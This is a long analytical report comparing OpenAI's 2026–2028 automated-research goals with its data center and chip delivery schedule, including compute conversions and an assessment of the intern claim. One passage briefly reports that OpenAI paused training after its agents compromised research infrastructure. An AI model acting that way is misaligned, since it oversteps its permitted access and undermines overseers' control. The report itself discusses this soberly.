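# OpenAI's AI research milestones compared with its compute delivery schedule

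## What is being compared, and the units used

OpenAI has set dates by which it wants AI systems to do AI research. It has also signed deals for tens of gigawatts of computing capacity, several times what it runs today, with most of it due between late 2026 and 2030. Comparing the two schedules shows whether the new capacity can arrive in time to help with the research goals, or whether OpenAI has to reach them with the chips it already has.

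In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and the researcher is one that can carry out larger projects mostly on its own. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the intern goal met in *Research acceleration* and kept the 2028 date. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most intellectual work, has no deadline. Altman wrote in a September 2024 essay that it might come in "a few thousand days", and a thousand days is about two years and nine months.

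The main suppliers are Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Oracle is a cloud company that fills data centers with chips and rents out their use. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, and a larger capacity deal followed that July. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, signed a letter of intent with OpenAI in September 2025. AMD, its main rival, and Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI design its own chip, announced agreements in October 2025. Oracle sells the use of a running site while the other three sell chips, so the same gigawatt can be included in two announcements. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle owns the chips and Nvidia made them.

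### What the compute is for

AI research uses compute, the work that AI chips can do, for three things: large training runs, smaller experiments, and running the AI agents that now do part of the research.

A large training run occupies one big cluster for months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. They found the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax (22.6% on final runs) and Z.ai (12.3%).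 Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. The OpenAI figure also relies on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, before the year had ended.

The split between record-size training runs and small experiments affects how to read a delivery schedule. A record-size run needs many chips in one place, so it may have to wait for a particular campus. Small experiments can run on whatever capacity is free, so extra chips almost anywhere speed them up.

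Agents are the newest and fastest-growing use of compute. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor, and that the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices. By October the figures were 5.7 workdays per researcher and $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At $2,400 a day, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million of agent time over 250 working days. This estimate is low because the median doesn't reflect the heaviest users, and in August the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Even so, it is a small share of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But the median roughly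 quadrupled in two months, and if that growth continued, the share would not stay small for long.

OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" for progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that both its agents and its chip supply had grown by then, and its data cannot separate the two causes.

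Chips also move easily between uses. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by a further 59%, and work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Because no building is tied to a particular research target, the comparison has to use total capacity and an estimate of the share that goes to research.

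### From gigawatts to chips

Companies describe data centers by electrical power because power and cooling limit how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and a 1 GW site draws about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site's stated capacity is its maximum draw, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that.

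IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Mixing the two measures can produce errors of hundreds of megawatts. Crusoe (2025), the builder of the Abilene campus, gives 1.2 GW of facility power for its eight buildings, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power for the same buildings.

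Power still does not give the amount of compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this. It divides a cluster's peak speed by that of one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the precision most large training runs use. The first Abilene building, with 103 MW of IT power, shows the method:

1. Find the IT power behind one chip. The building holds Nvidia B200 chips in racks that Nvidia calls GB200 NVL72. Each chip draws up to 1,200 watts. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.53 and the networking and management equipment by another 1.14, both factors from Epoch AI. So 1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 2,090 watts.
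2. Divide the building's power by it: 103,000,000 ÷ 2,090 ≈ 49,300 chips. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000, so take 50,000.
3. Find the speed of one chip. NVIDIA lists 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, or 10 × 10¹⁵ each. That figure assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, which most training does not allow, so halve it to 5 × 10¹⁵.
4. Divide by the H100: 5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 2.53 H100e per chip.
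5. Multiply: 50,000 × 2.53 ≈ 126,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure is 127,000.

Step 2 also helps prevent a misreading of Crusoe's announcement, which refers to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a whole rack of 72 chips, so the literal total would be 3.6 million. A GB200 is a module holding two B200 chips, so counting modules instead would give 100,000. 103 MW is not enough to power either number of chips.

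The result, about 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, holds only for this generation of chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e on 1,750 MW at the New Mexico site, which is still under construction. That is 2.9 million per gigawatt, so a gigawatt delivered in 2028 may provide more compute than two delivered in 2026. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, which included older chips, had less compute per gigawatt, with about 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 GW.

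All of these are estimates of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and an error of that size is enough to move a delivery milestone by some months.

### The stages of a gigawatt

Before it does any research, a gigawatt passes through six stages, and the vocabulary of company statements usually gives away which one they mean.

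| Stage | Usual wording | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | "plans", "pipeline", "letter of intent", "up to" | A binding contract, a site, the money |
| Contracted | "secured", "signed", "leased", "contracted power" | The building |
| Under construction | "broke ground", "on track", "when complete" | Power, chips |
| Powered | "energized" | Most or all of the chips |
| Chips installed | "delivered" | Testing, and the customer's first jobs |
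| In use | "live", "operational", "active power" | The rest of the campus |

In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced five new sites that brought the Stargate "pipeline" to nearly 7 GW. Goldman (2025) reported the figure in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, along with Oracle's remark that Abilene was already up and running. Both statements were fair, but Epoch AI's dates show Abilene's first building only then reaching full operation, so about 0.1 GW of IT power was in use, compared with nearly 7 GW in the pipeline.

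A contract is firmer than a plan, but it doesn't show how many chips are running. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). All 10 GW belongs in the contracted row, and none of it in the rows below. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's cloud providers, publishes both its contracted and active power, so it is a useful gauge of the gap between them. At the end of 2025 it had about 3.1 GW contracted and a little over 850 MW active. By mid-2026 The Energy Mag gave figures of 3.7 GW and 1.5 GW, which raised the active share from just over a quarter to about two fifths. OpenAI faces this gap too, and *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) describes it looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW to use while the gigawatt projects are being built.

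Getting from power to working chips takes less time. Oracle began bringing racks into Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational in late September, so filling it took about three months. CoreWeave also reported three months in May 2025 and had reduced the time to weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

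"Delivered" needs the most care because its meaning depends on who uses it. A construction firm could call a data hall delivered while it is still empty. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight Abilene buildings to its customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns them.

### The three possible answers

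The lag is the time researchers need, after new chips start running, to run experiments on them, train a model and test it. The comparison is therefore between the target date and the date the chips start running plus the lag. If the lag were nine months (an illustrative figure), chips would have to be running by June 2027 to help with a March 2028 target.

If a target date falls before new compute is delivered, OpenAI has to reach the target with existing chips, better methods or a larger share of compute for research, and the new sites will serve customers or later goals. Epoch AI expects the full New Mexico campus at the end of 2028, so it would come too late for the March 2028 target, whatever the lag turns out to be.

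A research milestone can fall within about a quarter of the delivery of the compute it depends on. This timing is the most vulnerable to delays, since a late substation or a slow chip shipment could push the milestone back.

A milestone's target date can also fall well after the compute it needs is delivered. If OpenAI then missed the date, a shortage of chips would not explain it. Safety concerns could. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

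The comparison runs in this order:

1. Fix a date for each target, and a test that would show whether OpenAI had met it.
2. Apply the test to the intern, whose date has passed.
3. Read the promised delivery dates from the supply contracts, noting for each gigawatt whether it is IT or facility power and whether another supplier has already counted it.
4. Check those dates against the building sites, and move each gigawatt to the stage it has really reached.
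5. Convert the operational part to H100e, add it up by quarter, and take off the share that serves customers.
6. Estimate the lag, as a range.
7. Add the lag to the delivery dates, and see whether each target falls before, with or after the compute.
8. Repeat with the high and low estimates, and note which inputs change the answer.

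## Fixing the date and test of each target

The first step is to give each target a date and a test. OpenAI has specified the dates for the intern and the researcher much more fully than the tests, so part of this step is deciding what to hold the company to.

### The October 2025 livestream

OpenAI first gave both research dates on October 28, 2025, in a livestream about its new corporate structure, transcribed as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. By March 2028 it wanted "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher. He warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates, but said it was currently planning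 around them.

Altman repeated the dates with more hedging. He thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and a "legitimate AI researcher" by the second, and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

The next day Altman summarized the livestream in a post on X. Kellogg (2025) reproduced the post's opening paragraph, on the research goals, in *automated research*. Altman described "internal goals" of having an intern "by September of 2026 running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) and then "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but that he was publishing it because the possible impact made openness a matter of public interest.

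The GPU figure is the only amount of compute in these statements, and it applies only to the intern. "Hundreds of thousands" could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000 chips. If they were all Nvidia B200s, at the Abilene figures of 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e per chip, they would draw about 0.4 to 1.9 GW and provide about 500,000 to 2.3 million H100e. The low end would have taken about 30% of the compute of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and the high end would have exceeded the fleet's total.

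It isn't clear what the chips were for. "Running on" suggests that the intern would use them while it worked, and Pachocki also linked the intern to using a significant amount of compute. If so, the chips could be spread over many sites, unlike those for a large training run.

OpenAI gave no chip count for the automated researcher. Pachocki came closest on the livestream, when he said people should be willing to use entire data centers for problems as important as scientific breakthroughs. In March 2026 he described the 2028 system as "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Both remarks suggest that the researcher will need a lot of compute to run as well as to train, but neither gives an amount, so any figure must be an outside estimate.

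### What would count as success

On the livestream, Pachocki measured progress by how long a task would take a person. He estimated that the models of that time could handle tasks of about five hours, because they could match the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. In March 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that the intern would be a system for tasks "that would take a person a few days", as quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

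In an April podcast, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he said the two systems differ in "the span of time that we would have it work mostly autonomously", or in how specific their instructions have to be. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or for running an evaluation differently. Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to manage an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment" (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

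A task's length can be measured by the time a person would need (human time) or the time a system spends on it (running time). The Decoder reported Pachocki's remark that AI could finish over a weekend experiments that once took him a week of coding, so the same work takes a week of human time and two days of running time. Human time is the better measure for a test because faster chips shorten running time without making the system more capable. OpenAI's September 2026 definition of the intern also uses human time, as it refers to tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

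That definition has no pass mark, though. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed to its three qualifiers: the tasks are well defined, a person is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. A system could arguably fit that wording whether it finished one such task in ten or nine in ten. A fair test of the intern therefore has to measure how often it succeeds at tasks of that length and how often a person has to step in. In OpenAI's favor, Pachocki had stated the few-day standard six months before the deadline, so the company did not invent it when it declared the goal met.

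The researcher is harder to test because OpenAI has not fixed how long a "larger" project is. Altman said on the livestream that it was more useful to set this goal "and define what that means" than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. OpenAI has not yet given a detailed definition of the researcher. In the March 2026 interview, Pachocki said that AI was not at a level where he would "let it take the reins and design the whole thing", so design is one ability that the researcher needs and that spring's models lacked.

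A workable test would have four conditions:

- A person gives the system a goal and leaves the method to it.
- The project would take a skilled researcher several months.
- The system designs the experiments, runs them and interprets the results.
- People may review the outcome, but they don't steer the work along the way.

"Several months" is a judgment, chosen to be clearly longer than the intern's few days. A stricter test could require the system to choose its own research questions, but that would go beyond what Pachocki described in 2025. If the test allowed frequent steering, a reliable intern could pass it. The most generous reading of "By March of 2028" is March 31, and a month either way matters little when the lag is probably several months long.

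### How the wording has moved

OpenAI spoke more confidently about the intern as the date approached. In the April podcast, Pachocki called the rapid growth of coding tools a signal that "something here is on track" and said "we have the pieces that we mostly just need to put together". In September, the company said it had met the goal.

OpenAI has become more confident about its planned AI researcher, going from "may totally fail" in October 2025 to "strong progress" in September 2026, but its description of the system has become looser. In March 2026, according to Hvylya, the 2028 system was going to be a team of AI agents working on problems too large or complex for people alone. In June, Altman and Pachocki published *Built to benefit everyone: our plan*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *奥特曼押注2028* that, under the plan, AI systems might be doing a considerable part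 of the research alongside OpenAI's staff by March 2028. In September OpenAI described a researcher "that can work under human supervision".

The June wording would need a different test because it is about a share of the work. Thousands of interns could do a considerable part of OpenAI's research without any of them being able to run a project. The September wording is ambiguous because it could mean a supervisor who reads the final report, which is compatible with the 2025 goal, or one who corrects the work every few hours, which is not. The stronger language of September 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI is closer to its 2025 goal, since part of the change may come from an easier target. The October 2025 description is the better standard for judging OpenAI because it came first and the company has not withdrawn it.

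The date has also become more conditional. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would slow or stop development of systems that it could not make safe enough. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. He saw keeping people part of that process as the main difficulty. Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman said in a podcast released on December 6, 2026 that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" such self-improvement may go. OpenAI could therefore choose to miss the March 2028 date even if it had all the chips it needed.

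### A few thousand days

The statement about superintelligence comes from *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), which Altman published on his personal blog on September 23, 2024, thirteen months before the livestream. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", and added that "it may take longer" but that he was confident of getting there eventually.

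He gave no test. On the livestream, Pachocki described superintelligence as systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes" and thought it might be less than a decade away. He also said that AI had already passed people on several axes, so the date depends heavily on which axes count. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in a February 2026 speech in New Delhi that superintelligence would, at some point in its development, run a major company better than any executive, including himself. This example of what it might do doesn't settle where superintelligence begins. The definition used here covers most intellectual work, so a single impressive skill would not meet it.

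The essay also has less to do with data centers than its date might suggest. Altman argued that unless compute becomes cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips, AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. That passage, which Siegler quoted at length, is about who gets to use AI. The link to capability comes from Altman's remark elsewhere in the essay that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, "got predictably better with scale", which Lockwood picked out in notes also titled *The Intelligence Age*. The remark is a reason to expect more compute to bring superintelligence closer, but Altman did not say how much compute that would take.

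The shortest natural reading of "a few thousand days" is 2,000 days, though many people would take "a few" to mean at least three. A period of 1,000 days, which would end on June 20, 2027, counting from the day of the essay, is too short to be "a few thousand". The upper end is a matter of taste. OODA Loop read the phrase as within the next decade, or up to about 3,650 days, and 4,000 is still a fair reading. The gap between 2,000 and 4,000 days is almost five and a half years.

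Altman has since given shorter estimates. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He gave years for other advances, such as systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, but not for superintelligence. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he went further in New Delhi, saying that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them.

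| Days after the essay | Date | Statement it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | June 20, 2027 | None |
| About 1,240 | February 2028 | Altman's "couple of years", from New Delhi |
| 1,255 to 1,285 | March 2028 | OpenAI's target for the automated AI researcher |
| 1,560 | December 31, 2028 | Altman on intellectual capacity in data centers |
| 2,000 | March 16, 2030 | Shortest natural reading of "a few thousand days" |
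| 3,000 | December 10, 2032 | "A few" read as three |
| 4,000 | September 6, 2035 | A long reading of "a few" |
| 4,052 | October 28, 2035 | End of Pachocki's decade |

The New Delhi estimate is about two years earlier than the low end of the essay's range, so it replaces the essay's estimate rather than narrowing it. The two may also describe different things, because "early versions" sets a lower bar. Altman's more recent remarks don't help with the date. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covered his comments that July about the singularity, a supposed point at which AI advances too quickly for people to follow or control. But in the December podcast he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which would put it in the future again.

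This range is too wide to treat as a single date on a delivery schedule. Most of OpenAI's contracted capacity is due between late 2026, around day 800, and the end of 2030, which is day 2,290. At 2,000 days, some of that capacity would still be undelivered. At 3,000 days, all of it would have been running for nearly two years, if the suppliers deliver on time. Comparing the deliveries with the midpoint of the range would give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on the choice of midpoint. The alternative is to compare them separately with 2,000 days, 4,000 days and Altman's February 2028 estimate, and accept that the results may differ.

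The essay's claim also has no date by which it could be proved wrong. Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in that time but might take longer, so its absence in 2040 would not contradict him. With an agreed test, anyone could check on April 1, 2028 whether the researcher target had been met.

### Common misreadings

The most common error is reading a goal as a forecast. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) describes the livestream goals as something OpenAI "expects." In July 2026 The Information wrote that Altman had "believed" the company would have the intern by September. On the livestream, Altman had called the dates plausible, which is weaker than calling them likely.

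In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, so readers can check it. His figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's target, because it covers any developer, allows nine more months and describes a more demanding event.

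Whether the date is a goal or a forecast affects what a mismatch in the schedules would mean. A company that forecast an automated researcher for March 2028 would presumably have taken its own chip deliveries into account, so its date would be some evidence that enough compute was coming in time. OpenAI may have set its goal partly to focus its staff, which a company can do without being sure it will have the means to meet the goal. The March 2028 date therefore does not imply that OpenAI expects any particular campus to be ready by then.

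It is also a mistake to treat the intern, the researcher and superintelligence as stages of one forecast. TechRadar's headline referred to "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028", although Altman had offered the researcher goal as an alternative to arguing about AGI. The intern and researcher are company goals that Pachocki and Altman presented together, while the "few thousand days" estimate for superintelligence came from an essay on Altman's blog. Meeting the intern goal would be little evidence of whether superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2035, and missing the researcher goal would not contradict the essay. Even their order is uncertain, because Altman's New Delhi estimate puts early superintelligence around February 2028, a month before the target date for the researcher, which is supposed to automate the research leading to superintelligence.

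Some accounts also attach the wrong compute to the targets. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) applied the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" to both the intern and the researcher. That would imply that OpenAI already has enough chips for the researcher, but OpenAI has never said how many the researcher needs. TechRadar also mistook the intern for a product that OpenAI would launch to the public. The goals are internal, so OpenAI can meet them with research compute alone, and the capacity that serves customers counts only if the company moves it to research.

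## Checking whether the intern target was met

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had reached the intern goal, more than three weeks before the deadline. It didn't say which measurement was decisive, so anyone checking the claim has to work from the figures the company published. OpenAI released some with the announcement and more on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

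Both posts mix evidence of use, such as how long agents run and what they cost, with evidence of success at the tasks researchers give them. Only the evidence of success is relevant to the definition.

### How much researchers use agents

The median OpenAI researcher spent $14 a day on agents in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August, according to the investor Tunguz. Until June, the research organization's agents together ran for less time than its staff worked, so the climb to 3.1 agent workdays per human workday took less than three months. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers were spending $23,000 a day in the autumn.

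None of this shows that the agents did the work properly. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures running time, not discoveries, successful experiments or productivity. A botched eight-hour experiment adds as much to the ratio as a successful one of the same length. OpenAI seems to agree, since its November post lists agent usage under "Inputs".

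One piece of usage evidence does give some indication of quality. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell in a main internal support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those requests. People presumably asked their colleagues less often because the agents' answers were good enough. But OpenAI describes this evidence as anecdotal, and fixing a broken experiment is a much smaller job than a few days of research.

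### How often agents succeed

For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. Over the preceding six months, however, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

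If fewer than half of the successes were unaided, the agents' unaided success rate was below 50% even if they succeeded at every task of that length, which they surely did not.

For shorter work, the November post estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

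### The definition, clause by clause

The target, as OpenAI worded it, requires well-defined tasks, a person directing the work, and some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The agents clearly carry out well-defined research tasks. Monitoring a training run is something a junior researcher might do, and 79% is a respectable score. The 25% for inference code is poor, but the definition doesn't require the intern to be good at everything.

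Human direction is harder to judge because the phrase could mean assigning a task and coming back for the result, or correcting the agent every half hour. In April Pachocki had described the intern in terms of how long it would work "mostly autonomously", which suggests something closer to the first. But human interns also need correcting, so some correction doesn't rule out calling the agent an intern. An agent that needed one correction in a six-hour task would still save a researcher most of a day, while one that needed ten might save no time. OpenAI reported only whether there had been at least one correction, so the evidence fits the clause but doesn't show how much the human help mattered.

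The evidence is weakest for the part of the target about tasks that take a few days. The longest tasks OpenAI discusses in the text of its September post take four to eight hours, at most one working day. It gives no success rate there for tasks of two or three days, which are the ones that set the intern apart from an ordinary coding assistant.

It's possible to make a rough estimate. The usual yardstick for this is the time horizon. In the definition from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, so two points are enough to draw the curve:

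1. The first point comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of AI forecasts that uses OpenAI's November data. Naam compares a projected horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success and finds it 133 times as long. So the internal horizon is 26.7 ÷ 133 ≈ 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.
2. The other point is the 46% at two to four hours. The middle of that range, on a scale of doublings, is about 2.8 hours.
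3. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and success at 46% means odds of 0.85 to 1. Getting from 12 minutes to 2.8 hours takes 3.8 doublings, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about two thirds.
4. Carry the curve on to 16 and 24 hours, which are two and three working days.

| Task length in human time | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | Naam's comparison |
| 2–4 hours | 46% | OpenAI, October 2026 |
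| 16 hours | about 24% | Extrapolated |
| 24 hours | about 20% | Extrapolated |

OpenAI's agents could probably finish between a fifth and a quarter of few-day tasks on their own in October, and more with steering. These percentages are rough because the real curve could bend at either end. But the definition requires only that some of the intern's tasks be this long, and a success rate of one in five is enough for that.

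The October 2025 version of the goal had two parts that the September definition leaves out. Pachocki had said the interns would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. In September, OpenAI said many staff had the "broader impression" that this was happening, but cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its usage figures. Altman had said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but OpenAI gave no chip count when it declared the goal met.

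### OpenAI as its own examiner

The most common objection to the announcement is that OpenAI graded its own work. Gear Live complained that the company had "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade." OpenAI also had a reason to want a pass, since Altman had called the two research goals the "core thrust of our research program" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

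OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and acknowledges several limits in its method. Its usage data cover most but not all of the tools its staff use, and it counts everyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. The success charts leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which The Rundown AI also noted.

That last exclusion could matter a great deal. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, clearly succeed at 40, clearly fail at 30, and have unclear results on the other 30. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks it dropped. It also left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Tasks lasting several days are probably rare, so this rule may have removed the evidence needed to support the claim.

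Researchers also choose what to delegate, and this could bias the success rate in either direction. The rate would overstate the agents' ability if researchers delegated only tasks they expected an agent to manage, and understate the agents' improvement if they delegated harder tasks as their confidence grew.

OpenAI published several numbers that a company interested only in advertising would have left out, including the interventions, the 25% and the summer's training pause. An outside examiner wouldn't necessarily have told the public more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the assessment's main conclusion: capabilities were advancing about twice as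 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can check more of OpenAI's reasoning than of METR's, but no outside examiner has vouched for OpenAI's conclusions.

An ideal study would compare researchers working with and without agents. METR (2026) explained in July that there is so little evidence of this kind because it is very difficult to get an accurate estimate from the experiment.

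### METR's tests of public models

The best outside evidence on task length came out two days after OpenAI's second post. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, at 50% success on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That trend implies a horizon of about 17 hours when OpenAI made its announcement on September 6. This is just over two working days, around the lower edge of "a few days".

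This supports OpenAI's claim, but it should be read cautiously. METR tested public models from any company, so the result is not a test of OpenAI's intern. Measurements of time horizons this long have also been uncertain. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. One reason for the uncertainty was a shortage of long tasks. METR's earlier suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of them and had estimated the rest. Scoring rules also affect the estimates. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one way of counting disputed runs pushed the horizon beyond 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR didn't consider any of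 its three estimates for the model robust.

The 27 hours is also far above what OpenAI saw internally, where the curve above reaches 50% at a little over two hours. Better models don't explain the difference, because Naam's estimate of what METR's tests would show for the same models OpenAI's staff used was still 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success. A likelier explanation is that the tasks differ. METR's tasks are clearly stated and have answers that a computer can check. Real requests are often vague or depend on things the agent doesn't know, and Naam also discusses the objection that some may be impossible.

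The choice between the two measures depends on how strictly one reads "well-defined". METR's tasks are well defined almost by design, so its result is arguably the closer match to OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's own figures are the better guide to how useful the intern is at work.

### What separates the intern from the researcher

If one of the larger projects in the March 2028 target takes a skilled person three months, that is about 500 hours of work. Starting from METR's 27 hours, the horizon would need 4.2 doublings to reach 500 hours. At 3.6 months each, it would get there in late February 2028, just in time. Starting from the roughly two hours implied by OpenAI's own data, the horizon would need 7.9 doublings and get there about a year later, in early 2029. Both dates assume that the doubling time holds and that a 50% success rate is enough. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has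 grown much more slowly than METR's trend, which would push the later date back further.

The gap involves research judgment as well as task length. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. METR's November tests included some work of this kind, and the models did badly at it. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't easily check a choice of research direction.

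Uneven ability would also hurt a researcher more than an intern. If an intern is bad at inference code, its supervisor can give that job to somebody else, but a system running a whole project has to complete every step. At October's rates, a project that required monitoring one training run and writing one piece of inference code would succeed about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25), assuming the two tasks were independent and the system got one try at each.

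### The date to use

September 2026 is a reasonable date for when OpenAI met its intern target, as it defined it. By then, agents were finishing day-long tasks with some correction, and the best public models could do about half of METR's well-specified two-day tasks. Agents probably reached this level slightly before the announcement, because OpenAI's success data end in July, but the published figures don't show exactly when.

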